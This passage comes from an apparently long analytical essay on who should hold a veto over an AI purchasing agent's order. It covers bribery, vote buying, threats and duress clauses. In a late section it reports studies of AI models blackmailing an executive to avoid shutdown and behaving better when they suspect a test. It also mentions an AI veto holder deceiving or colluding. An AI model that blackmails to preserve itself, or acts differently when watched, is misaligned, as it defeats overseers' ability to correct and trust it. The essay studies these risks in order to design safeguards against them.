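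The table compares the candidates for the parts order. The speeds are rough estimates, and the rules on who can sue vary between countries.

| Holder | Who pays it | What it can observe | Speed | Who can sue it | Failure it is most exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Nobody, but it gains from escape | Its own needs, and whatever the agent shows it | Hours | The supplier | Wrongful veto when prices fall |
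| Developer | The principal, as a customer | The agent's logs, but little about the factory | Hours to days | The principal, and the supplier if it has a contract | Capture by its own commercial interests |
| Independent professional | Ideally both firms | Documents that the terms entitle it to | Days | Both firms, if both signed its contract | Bribery |
| Panel | Ideally both firms | The same documents | Days to weeks | Both firms, unless the law protects its members as arbitrators | Missed veto through delay or deadlock |
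| Court | The state and the parties | Evidence that the parties submit | Months to years | Usually nobody, but the loser can appeal | A decision that comes too late |
| Another AI system | Whoever hires its operator | Any records it receives | Seconds | Nobody, but the firms can sue the operator | Deception by the agent, or collusion with it |

For the parts order, the best veto holder is probably an independent engineer under a contract signed by both firms, together with the $1 million cancellation fee. An AI system can check the drawings and flag problems, and a court can hear any dispute afterwards. For a routine purchase of standard goods, the engineer would cost more than the protection is worth, and the principal can keep the veto if it pays a fee for using it.

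## Preventing the counterparty from buying the veto holder

The principal has a reason to corrupt the engineer. The supplier has one too if the engineer discovers that the agent worked from an outdated drawing and is about to cancel.

### The price of a bribe

A veto would cost the supplier $3 million, so it would pay up to that much to stop one. The principal would lose $8 million from a recall and could outbid the supplier, but it doesn't know about the fault because it was relying on the engineer to find it.

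Suppose an engineer caught taking a bribe would lose $5 million in fines, damages and future earnings, and the chance of being caught is 20%. Her expected penalty is $1 million. If she cares only about money, that is also her reservation price *R*, and any bribe between $1 million and $3 million leaves both her and the supplier better off.

If *d* is the probability of detection and *P* is the penalty, then *R* = *d* × *P*, and bribery stops paying once *R* reaches $3 million. That requires a 60% chance of detection if the penalty is $5 million, or a $15 million penalty if the chance of detection is 20%. A 60% detection rate is hard to achieve because a missed veto leaves so little trace. Few engineers have $15 million, so most of a penalty that size would go uncollected.

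This calculation assumes that the veto holder keeps the bribe even if she is caught. If a court would take it back, she needs $1.25 million to cover the same risk, because she has only a four-in-five chance of keeping the money. The detection rate needed to deter her then falls from 60% to 37.5%, so confiscation is well worth having if someone can find the money.

### Salary, bonds and conscience

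A high salary gives the engineer more to lose. If the job pays $200,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere, and she expects to keep it for ten years, dismissal costs her another $2 million. At a 20% chance of detection, that raises *R* by only $400,000, and somebody has to pay the extra $2 million in salary. *An Experimental Bribery Game* (Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner, 1999) cites a finding by Van Rijckeghem and Weder that corruption is lower where public officials earn more relative to manufacturing workers. It is uncertain whether the higher pay reduces corruption, since well-run governments may also pay better.

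A bond is a deposit that the engineer forfeits if she is caught. A $2 million bond also raises *R* by $400,000, but an honest engineer gets it back, so the only cost is the interest. The bond has to be held until a hidden fault would show, perhaps two years. The engineer should forfeit it for taking a bribe but not for overlooking a fault, or a nervous engineer will cancel every order she has doubts about.

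Conscience adds an amount *m* that doesn't depend on detection, so *R* = *d* × *P* + *m*. If the engineer would refuse anything under $500,000 even when certain of never being caught, *R* rises to $1.5 million. Some people's *m* is probably far higher than any bribe a supplier could offer, but neither firm can see it, whereas both can check a bond.

### Three holders instead of one

The obvious next step is to appoint more engineers. Suppose there are three, each with a reservation price of $1 million, and *k* of them must agree to veto. To block a veto, the supplier has to buy 4 − *k* engineers, leaving fewer than *k* honest ones, which costs (4 − *k*) million dollars. Someone who wants a wrongful veto has to buy *k* engineers, which costs *k* million dollars.

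| Engineers who must agree to a veto | Cost of blocking a correct veto | Cost of buying a wrongful veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $3 million |

The two costs always add up to $4 million, so each extra signature that guards against wrongful vetoes makes it $1 million cheaper to block a correct one.

Suppose a wrongful veto is worth $1.5 million to someone, such as a rival supplier or a principal who has found a lower price. On a panel of three engineers, buying a wrongful veto is profitable if any one of them can veto. If two or three must agree, the supplier can profitably block a correct veto. So no panel of three makes both unprofitable. A panel of five in which any two can veto would, because blocking a correct veto would cost $4 million and buying a wrongful one would cost $2 million. But the firms would have to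 pay five engineers and show the confidential drawings to all of them.

The table may be too pessimistic, because it treats each bribe as a separate risk. If the supplier bribes two engineers and discovering either bribe exposes both, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Each engineer then wants $1.8 million, and the pair costs $3.6 million, more than the supplier would pay. This is a good reason to investigate the whole panel whenever one member is suspected.

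### Votes that cost almost nothing to buy

The table may also be far too optimistic. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can sometimes control a committee at no cost by offering to pay extra for decisive votes.

Suppose that on the panel where two of three engineers must agree to a veto, each engineer would lose $1 million if a harmful order stood, however she voted, because the recall would ruin the whole panel's reputation. The supplier offers each of them $100 for voting to let the order stand, plus $1 million if her vote is decisive. One engineer's payoffs are then as follows.

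| How the other two vote | She votes to cancel | She votes to let the order stand |
|---|---|---|
| Both to cancel | $0 | $100 |
| One each way | $0 | $100, because the $1 million payment covers her loss |
| Both to let it stand | −$1,000,000 | −$999,900 |

She is $100 better off voting for the supplier in every row, and so are her colleagues. All three vote to let the order stand, so no single vote is decisive and the supplier never has to pay the $1 million. It has bought the panel for $300, and each engineer has lost nearly $1 million. A single engineer with the same concerns would have charged the full $1 million.

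Talking beforehand doesn't help the engineers, because each still gains by taking the $100 whatever the others have promised. A binding contract would help, such as one requiring anyone who votes with the supplier to compensate those who don't. Dal Bó notes that this requires substantial funds and a means of enforcement, and suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose for legislators.

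The scheme also fails when the supplier needs every vote. If any one engineer can veto the order, each vote to let it stand is decisive, so the supplier must pay all three in full. But the same rule lets someone else buy a wrongful veto for almost nothing, since that takes only one vote out of three. Dal Bó also considers letting members switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. If any member can do so alone, cheap capture disappears, but a real committee whose members disagree would get very little done.

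Making engineers personally responsible for their votes is a more practical defence. Let *a* be what an engineer loses if the harmful order stands, and *c* what she loses by voting for it, through legal risk or a bad conscience. The supplier will choose the cheaper of two offers. It can compensate two engineers in full, which costs 2(*a* + *c*), or it can pay each of the three *c* and promise to cover *a* only for an engineer whose vote is decisive, which costs 3*c*. If each engineer's $1 million loss comes entirely from her vote, the panel costs $2 million, as in the earlier table. If half comes from her vote and half from the outcome, it costs $1.5 million. If it all comes from the outcome, because the members share the blame equally however they vote, the cost is close to zero.

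Secret ballots also raise the price. If the supplier can't see who voted which way, it can pay only for the outcome and has to compensate two engineers fully. But secrecy makes it harder to hold each engineer responsible for her vote. In Dal Bó's model, secrecy is the better protection unless *c* is more than twice *a*. For a panel of engineers, a reasonable compromise is to hide the votes from both firms but show them to the body that licenses the engineers, provided that no engineer can prove to the supplier how she voted.

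Later work supports the warning about committee size. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) found in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* that the cheapest strategy is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority, whose members accept because they expect the proposal to pass anyway. Requiring a larger majority and having diverse members make a committee more expensive to buy, while adding members, voting openly and voting in sequence make it cheaper. The panel of five is therefore safer than a panel of three only if its members have a lot to lose personally.

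### What bribes cost in Peru

Records of real bribes are rare, but Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, collected signed receipts and videotapes from the people he paid. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the sizes of the bribes he paid between 1998 and 2000.

| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many Montesinos needed |
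|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 for all judges | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more members for a majority in Congress |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

McMillan and Zoido explain the gap mainly by bargaining power. Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members in Congress, so he could replace anyone who asked for too much. He paid twelve to switch parties, so none of them could later hold out for more. Judges had an additional weakness because 73% of them held provisional posts by 1997, from which the government could dismiss them.

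One honest television channel, by contrast, could expose everything. In 2000, a cable channel that Montesinos had never bribed, with only tens of thousands of viewers, repeatedly broadcast a video of him paying a congressman $15,000. Other channels followed, and the government fell.

The comparison is imperfect because channel owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars might not have interested them. The figures for judges are also incomplete, and a secret-police chief can combine bribes with threats. The dollar amounts don't carry over to an engineer in a supply contract, but the pattern probably does. A veto holder is expensive to bribe if the briber needs her and her post is secure, and cheap otherwise.

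### Bribery in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate causes that the Peruvian records can't. Abbink and colleagues had pairs of students at the University of Bonn play a game for 30 rounds. A "firm" could send up to 9 talers (the experiment's currency) to an "official", who received triple that amount. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a favour, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. A purely selfish official would always take the money and choose the honest option, so a selfish firm would never pay.

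In practice, the firms sent 4.58 talers on average, and officials granted the favour in 64.5% of rounds. In a second version, each favour also cost 16 other participants 3 talers apiece, but the average payment (4.52 talers) and the rate of favours (65.0%) barely changed. The instructions never mentioned bribery, which may have made participants feel less guilty. Even so, relying on a veto holder's concern for strangers would be unwise.

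In a third version, each time an official accepted a payment, there was a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. Payments dropped to 2.93 talers and favours to about 43%. Someone who accepted a bribe in all 30 rounds ran a total risk of 8.6%, which is small compared with the possible gains, and most players underestimated it. People therefore seem to fear a small chance of losing everything more than the formula for *R* implies.

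A follow-up, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), kept the 0.3% risk but matched firms and officials at random in every round. The average payment fell by another 44%, to 1.65 talers, and favours fell by 67%, to 14.3% of rounds. Firms could no longer reward an official the next time they met, and officials became less likely to return a favour. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) similarly found that officials took the bribe and did nothing for it more often when they faced strangers.

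Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran a bribery game with 2,506 people in nine countries. In one version, a monitor could give up 5 points to report a bribe offer, with an even chance that the investor who made it would lose 20 points. Monitors gained nothing by reporting, so selfish ones would have stayed silent, yet investors offered significantly fewer bribes when a monitor was present. The deterrent effect depended on whether investors expected a report, and they often guessed wrong. For example, they feared German monitors most, although American monitors reported more. The supplier should therefore hear about the checks before it signs, because checks it doesn't know about won't deter it.

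### Bribes that need no trust

Rotation works in these games because a bribe normally depends on trust. The supplier can't sue an engineer who takes the money and cancels anyway, and the engineer can't sue a supplier that doesn't pay. Dal Bó's scheme needs even more trust, since each engineer has to believe that the supplier would pay $1 million for a decisive vote. Montesinos secured trust with monthly instalments and tapes that incriminated both sides.

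A counterparty can bribe a veto holder it has no relationship with by using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain*, built three such contracts to bribe validators, who maintain the Ethereum blockchain and vote on its next entries. The briber deposits the money and specifies what the validator must sign. The validator submits the signature, and the program checks it and pays, usually in the same transaction.

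Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that an attacker could split the chain with bribes of less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, and could persuade a validator to leave altogether for about $34,000. Validators had deposits of about $115 billion at stake, which many people take to be the cost of attacking the system. Both bribe figures come from models with profit-seeking validators, not from real attacks. The bribes are so small partly because the rules don't punish any of the actions involved, so the validators risk none of their deposits. A large bond therefore doesn't protect against a betrayal that isn't grounds for forfeiting it.

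An engineer who cancels orders by signing with a cryptographic key on a public blockchain would be open to the same method. A program could check that she had signed a wrongful veto, or that she had let the window close without vetoing. If a panel votes this way, the program could also identify which votes were decisive, as Dal Bó's scheme requires. Banning such programs from the blockchain that records the veto wouldn't solve the problem, because a briber could put the money on a different blockchain. *Cross Chain Bribery Contracts* (Tran, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this, although its example uses Ethereum's older system.

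Soóki-Tóth and colleagues also expect validators to run software that watches for offers and accepts any above a set threshold. The operator of an AI veto holder could do the same. The firms should therefore keep individual votes off public ledgers and publish only the panel's final decision.

### Capture without a payment

A supplier may not need to bribe anyone. Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year from other work for the supplier's parent company and expects to lose that work for five years if she cancels the order. Canceling would cost her $1.5 million. Letting the order stand might carry a 5% risk of the $5 million penalty, an expected loss of $250,000, because investigators would find no bribe. She may give the supplier the benefit of the doubt without ever thinking of herself as corrupt.

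The best evidence on funding comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of 473 plants got randomly assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency also rechecked some of the readings.

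Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that the new auditors reported more truthfully and that the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fee alone achieved. It still strongly supports having both firms pay the engineer a flat fee in advance and letting neither choose her alone.

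Careers can have the same effect as funding. Peru's provisional judges had to worry about keeping their posts, and one judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son. Dependence on information is harder to notice because it involves no money or favours. If the engineer sees only the supplier's test reports, the supplier has much of the real authority over her decision.

| Source of capture | What the firms can look for |
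|---|---|
| Funding | One firm and its affiliates provide a large share of her income, or her fee depends on her decision |
| Careers | She is discussing a job with one side, her relatives work there, or her appointment is short and one firm controls its renewal |
| Information | She has stopped asking for original records, or her reports repeat one firm's wording |

Her decisions can also be a sign of capture. If orders may exceed the principal's needs by up to 10%, and she repeatedly calculates the excess at 9%, someone else should redo the calculation. None of these signs proves capture. In a small industry, every competent engineer may have worked for both sides. In that case, the best the firms can do is know about her past work and have a second person check her decisions.

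### What the remedies cost

With a 30-day window, the veto saves the principal an average of $320,000 per order, so protection that costs more than that per order isn't worth buying for the principal's sake. The table shows how different measures affect the supplier's highest bribe and the engineer's reservation price. The figures are based on a 20% chance of detection, 5% annual interest and a two-year bond.

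| Measure | Supplier's highest bribe | Engineer's *R* | Average cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $1 million | None |
| $1 million cancellation fee | $2 million | $1 million | $40,000 in fees for correct vetoes |
| $2 million bond from the engineer | $3 million | $1.4 million | $200,000 in interest |
| $10 million bond from the engineer | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million in interest |
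| $5 million penalty on the supplier for bribery | $2 million | $1 million | Little, if the supplier can pay |
| $2 million reward to the engineer for proving a bribe offer | $3 million | $3 million | Nothing unless she claims it |

A bond large enough to deter bribery costs three times what the veto saves. Penalising the supplier is much cheaper. A dollar of expected penalty narrows the gap equally whether it falls on the supplier or the engineer, and the supplier, as a manufacturer, is more likely to have the money to pay. Together, the cancellation fee and the supplier's penalty reduce the highest bribe the supplier would pay to $1 million, so bribing even one engineer is not profitable.

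The reward works because an engineer who takes a bribe gives up the $2 million she could have had for reporting it. The supplier's penalty can fund the reward. She might invent or provoke an offer, so the reward should require evidence such as a recorded payment, and neither firm should decide whether she gets it. McMillan and Zoido suggest cash rewards and immunity for insiders who expose a corrupt network. Offering a similar reward to the supplier's own staff could raise the chance of detection, and with the cancellation fee in place, a 40% chance would be enough.

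Rotation also has a less obvious cost that Abbink's experiment didn't measure, because a newcomer doesn't know the factory. If she catches 70% of harmful orders where a regular engineer would catch 80%, the principal loses another $40,000 per order. Even if rotation ended bribery completely, it would be worthwhile only if the regular engineer had more than a one-in-eight chance of being bought. Rotation also does little against a single large bribe. Abbink points out that cities have bribed Olympic officials whom they would never deal with again. Rotation makes more sense for frequent small purchases, where an engineer would otherwise become familiar with one supplier.

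Disclosure takes little effort, but some disclosures help a briber. Both firms should know about the engineer's income, job offers and family ties. Publishing her name long in advance, however, gives a briber more time to approach her, and publishing a panel's individual votes lets a briber offer members payments that depend on whether their votes were decisive.

For the parts order, one engineer drawn by lot from the agreed list after signing is enough if the contract includes the cancellation fee, the supplier's penalty and the reward, so I would not add a panel.

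## Protecting the veto holder from threats

The cancellation fee, the supplier's penalty and the reward all make the engineer harder to bribe. A supplier that can't afford to bribe her may threaten her instead, for example with a lawsuit or an attack on her reputation. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found this kind of substitution among politicians. Better-paid politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and criminal groups used more violence against them.

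### Why power attracts threats

Schelling observed that having full control of their own actions doesn't always help people facing a threat. A robber can't force a bank clerk to open a vault that a time lock keeps shut until morning, and a robber who knows about the lock has no reason to threaten the clerk. For the same reason, some lorries carry a notice that the driver can't control the alarm and locks.

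The engineer's power to cancel a $10 million order gives people a reason to threaten her. She can't give up that power entirely and remain the veto holder, but she can give up parts of it, depending on what the threat is meant to achieve.

A version of the time lock helps when someone threatens the veto holder to make her file a wrongful veto. If the veto takes effect only three days after she files it, other people have time to find out that somebody forced her.

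Someone who wants to prevent a veto only needs the veto holder to stay silent until the window closes, so a lock that stops her from acting would make things worse. She is better protected if she acts early. Schelling gives the example of a numbered traffic ticket that a police officer can't erase. Once the officer has written down the licence number, the driver gains nothing by making threats, so a sensible officer writes it down before speaking to the driver.

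Similarly, an engineer who finds that the agent used an outdated drawing can file her veto before asking the supplier about the drawing, under terms that don't let her withdraw it. But the supplier may have a good explanation, so a second engineer could review the veto during the three-day delay and reverse it if it was based on a clear mistake. The supplier could threaten that engineer too, but only during those three days.

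### Combining bribes with threats

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a group that can use bribes and threats at the same time. The title means "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges and officials. The paper also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns, which are more likely than violence in a supply contract.

Suppose an official loses *c* by doing the group a favour, the group offers her a bribe *b*, and it will do her harm *p* if she refuses. She ends up with her wage plus *b* − *c* if she accepts and her wage minus *p* if she refuses, so she accepts whenever *b* is at least *c* − *p*. Each dollar of threatened harm therefore lowers the bribe needed by a dollar.

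The engineer's *c* is her reservation price of $1 million. If the supplier threatens a lawsuit that would cost her $0.6 million, the bribe falls to $0.4 million. The table shows how this affects the earlier protections. With the cancellation fee and the bribery penalty in place, the supplier would pay at most $1 million.

| Harm threatened | Bribe needed without the reward | Bribe needed with the $2 million reward |
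|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $3 million |
| $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |
| $1 million | Nothing | $2 million |
| $2 million | Nothing | $1 million |

Without the reward, even a moderate threat makes bribery profitable again. With it, the supplier has to threaten more than $2 million of harm to make bribery profitable. But the engineer earns the reward for proving a bribe offer, so she gets nothing for reporting a supplier that only makes threats, and that supplier also avoids the penalty for bribery. If she would lose the same $1 million by giving in, a threat of that size is enough without a bribe. The reward and the penalty should therefore cover threats as well as bribes.

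Threats are also cheap when they work. In the model, the group pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and carries out the threat only if she refuses. Suppose that 90% of engineers would give in, and that suing one who refuses costs the supplier $500,000. Leaving the other protections aside, a bribe alone costs the supplier $900,000 on average, while a smaller bribe backed by the threat of a lawsuit costs $410,000. If fewer than about 45% of engineers would give in, the threat costs more than it saves, so a list of engineers known to be stubborn protects everyone on it from threats.

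Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the official believes the threat. The engineer might reasonably doubt it, because suing her after the veto would cost the supplier $0.5 million and would not win back the order. The threat is more believable from a large company that deals with many engineers and wants the others to see that it carries out its threats.

Threats do harm even when they never change a decision, because they make the job less attractive. In the model, a threatened official ends up worse off by *p* whether she accepts or refuses, so able people stay out of public office. The paper gives an extreme example from 2002, when Colombia's largest guerrilla group demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months, the group had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. An engineer certain to face the $0.6 million lawsuit would want $0.6 million more in fees, nearly twice what the veto saves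 the principal on an average order.

One remedy is legal immunity. Dal Bó and colleagues find that it reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling real accusations from invented ones, because there it mostly protects honest officials, but that it mostly protects corrupt officials where courts do this well. In the parts contract, the two firms could avoid some of this trade-off by paying the engineer's legal costs for decisions made in good faith, while leaving her liable for taking bribes. If that cut what the lawsuit would cost her from $0.6 million to $0.1 million, the supplier would go back to offering $0.9 million.

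### The Andersons' trust

A contract can also take the power away from a person under threat. Lawyers who design offshore trusts do this with duress clauses, mostly to keep their clients' money away from courts. *FTC v. Affordable Media*, the best-known test of such a clause, shows the problems that can arise when the wrong person decides whether there is duress.

In 1995 Denyse and Michael Anderson, an American couple, set up a trust in the Cook Islands, a Pacific country. The Andersons and AsiaCiti, a local company, were the trustees. If an "event of duress" occurred where the couple lived, they would automatically stop being trustees, leaving AsiaCiti in sole charge. Under the deed, almost any court order restricting the trust's money counted as duress.

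The couple later earned commissions by selling investments in what turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, and put the money in the trust. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, sued them, and a judge in Nevada ordered them to bring the money back. They faxed AsiaCiti an instruction to return it. AsiaCiti refused, replying that the court order was an event of duress, and removed them as trustees. The Andersons then told the judge that they could not obey.

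But the couple were also the trust's protectors, who supervise the trustees. The deed let the protector decide what counted as duress and treated the protector's written certificate as conclusive. Judge Wiggins explained in *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999) that the couple could have got the money back simply by certifying that no event of duress had occurred. When the FTC revealed that they were protectors, they immediately tried to resign, which Wiggins took as a sign that they knew they were still in control. The Nevada judge had already jailed them for contempt, and the appeals court upheld the contempt finding.

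In December 1998, while still in custody, the Andersons signed documents that replaced AsiaCiti with a new company owned by the FTC and made that company the protector. The High Court of the Cook Islands (1999) first considered whether they had signed under duress. It decided that they had not, because both had sworn that they signed freely and, under the only authority the judge could find, duress depended on whether the imprisonment was lawful.

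The appointments failed instead because the deed barred protectors from using their powers for the benefit of any "excluded person", a list that included foreign courts and anyone with a claim against the couple. But their resignations were valid, so the trust had no protector and the protector's powers passed to AsiaCiti, the trustee. The judge thought this should not continue for long, because the protector could veto some of the trustee's own decisions.

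According to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, AsiaCiti paid the FTC $1.2 million in a 2002 settlement, against a judgment of $26.6 million.

### Who decides that the holder is under duress

The parts contract could provide that if an engineer is under duress, her veto passes to the next engineer on the list. The Anderson case suggests that someone else should decide whether she is under duress. Anyone who can force her to cancel the order can also force her to certify that nobody has threatened her. She should be able to report a threat, but her denial should not be enough to rule one out.

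Alper Law's *The Duress Clause in Cook Islands Trusts* recommends letting the foreign trustee decide whether the protector is under duress, with the protector's powers then passing automatically to a successor whom the court can't reach. This is quick, and it suits a firm that sells such trusts. But a trustee can gain from declaring duress, as AsiaCiti did when it took sole control of the trust. An engineer next in line for the veto would have a similar conflict of interest. The principal and the supplier would be no better judges of duress, since each would want to remove an engineer who is about to decide against it.

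A better choice for moving the veto to the next engineer is someone who neither holds the veto nor can inherit it, such as a lawyer both firms appoint. The lawyer should have no other power, so that someone who threatens the lawyer can force a change of engineer but cannot get an order cancelled or approved.

The clause's definition of duress should exclude court orders. The Andersons' deed included them because its purpose was to frustrate them, but in a supply contract that would let the engineer avoid a judge's order to hand over evidence of a bribe. The definition should include a private threat to sue that someone makes to influence a pending decision. A lawsuit that a supplier brings afterwards over a careless veto isn't duress, because the supplier is using its ordinary rights.

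### When a government applies the pressure

Governments can lawfully make larger threats than any supplier can. The AI company Anthropic has faced such a threat, which is relevant because the purchasing agent's developer is one candidate to hold the veto.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon barred two uses of its Claude models, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 where Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might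 use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and that the law in question did not cover its conduct. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could secretly alter a deployed model. Anthropic had no such access, could not enforce its usage terms by technical means, and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

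On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security.

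In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The two courts applied different laws and looked at different points in time. A developer may be unable to change a model after delivery but still have shaped, during training, what the model will refuse to do. The government's strongest point is that this influence works like a veto that the customer can't inspect and may discover only in an emergency. The government also argues, fairly, that elected leaders rather than a company should decide how the armed forces operate.

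That argument would apply to every developer, though, because they all train their models. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. If the Pentagon had simply bought from someone else, there would have been little to object to. Threatening a company's business across the defence industry is much closer to what Dal Bó and colleagues mean by punishment.

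Either view is a reason not to give the developer the veto over the parts order. If the appeals court is right, the developer already has more influence over the agent than the contract mentions, and the veto would add to it. If Henderson is right, a government can penalize the developer heavily for standing by its terms. Anthropic had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. A developer with that much at stake is unlikely to resist government pressure for long over a $10 million order.

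Governments can also disrupt a veto without meaning to. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An AI veto holder that ran on one of them would have missed 19 days of a 30-day window. The clause that transfers the veto should therefore cover a holder who loses access to essential tools, even without a threat.

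### Threats from the agent

The agent may also threaten the engineer. It usually has no money of its own to offer, but it may have read thousands of emails, and writing a threat takes almost no effort. In Dal Bó and colleagues' model, cheaper threats lead to more corruption and smaller bribes.

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways to prevent the shutdown other than blackmail, and ran the scenario 100 times with each model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

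Those models are now old, and the rates don't measure how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers knew of no real case. When they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

Later test results look better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training the models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their scores, but not their behaviour in separate audits.

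Newer models are also more likely to notice that they may be in a test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 did, a low rate of blackmail in the laboratory is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real purchase.

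The firms can protect the engineer without knowing how likely blackmail is. An agent can't threaten the engineer if it doesn't know who she is, has no access to her correspondence and can't contact her. She can send her questions through the lawyer and get records directly from the firms' systems. The supplier should also keep its own AI agents away from her.

### Comparing the defences

The table compares five measures for the parts order. Some work against only one of the two kinds of threat.

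| Measure | If someone forces a veto | If someone forces silence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day delay before a veto takes effect | Others have time to discover the threat | No help | The supplier may keep spending on tooling |
| Secret identity | The threatener has to find her first | The same | Her questions may give her away |
| Duress signal | She can seem to comply while alerting the lawyer | The same, if she has to report regularly | The outcome may reveal that she did not comply |
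| Holders in several countries | One government can't reach all of them | The same | The firms may be unable to sue a holder abroad |
| Automatic suspension | The forced veto has no effect | Someone else can still cancel the order | False claims of duress |

Keeping the veto holder's name secret is easy, but the supplier needs to know whom it is relying on. The firms can meet both needs by checking every engineer on the list before signing and having the lawyer draw the name in private afterwards. If the list has twenty engineers, a supplier that threatens one of them has a 5% chance of picking the veto holder. Threatening all twenty would take a lot of effort, and somebody would probably report it. Schelling notes that police forces get similar protection by rotating officers or assigning them in random pairs.

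A duress signal would let the engineer report a threat while seeming to comply with it. For example, she could have two codes for her weekly report, one of which secretly alerts the lawyer. Voters can need similar protection, and *Preventing Coercion in E-Voting* calls an electronic voting system coercion-resistant if they can always vote as they intend while seeming to do everything the coercer demands. But a voter's ballot is hidden among thousands of others, whereas a supplier that has frightened the engineer into not using her veto will notice if she cancels the order. The signal should therefore transfer the veto to another engineer, so that the first can truthfully say that somebody else made the decision.

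Spreading holders across countries mainly helps against governments. If a veto takes any two of three engineers, and each lives in a different country, a government that controls one of them can't force or block a veto. But the firms would have to pay for the panel, and distance also protects a dishonest holder. For the Andersons' investors, this meant that an American court could jail the couple but couldn't make AsiaCiti pay. For an ordinary parts order, it is enough for the next engineer in line to live in a different country from the first.

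Automatic suspension gives the most protection and is the easiest to abuse. Alper Law describes *FDIC v. Lewis*, in which a man who owed money under a judgment asked his foreign trustee for records and began the letter by saying he was under a court order. His letters to three American banks that month did not mention the order. A magistrate judge found that he had written the letter to the trustee partly to trigger the duress clause, and the court held him in contempt.

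A supplier could use the same trick. Even with the cancellation fee, it gains $2 million by stopping a correct veto. If a suspension doesn't pause the veto window, the supplier can report an invented threat on the twenty-ninth day and wait for the order to become binding. The window should therefore pause until the next engineer takes over.

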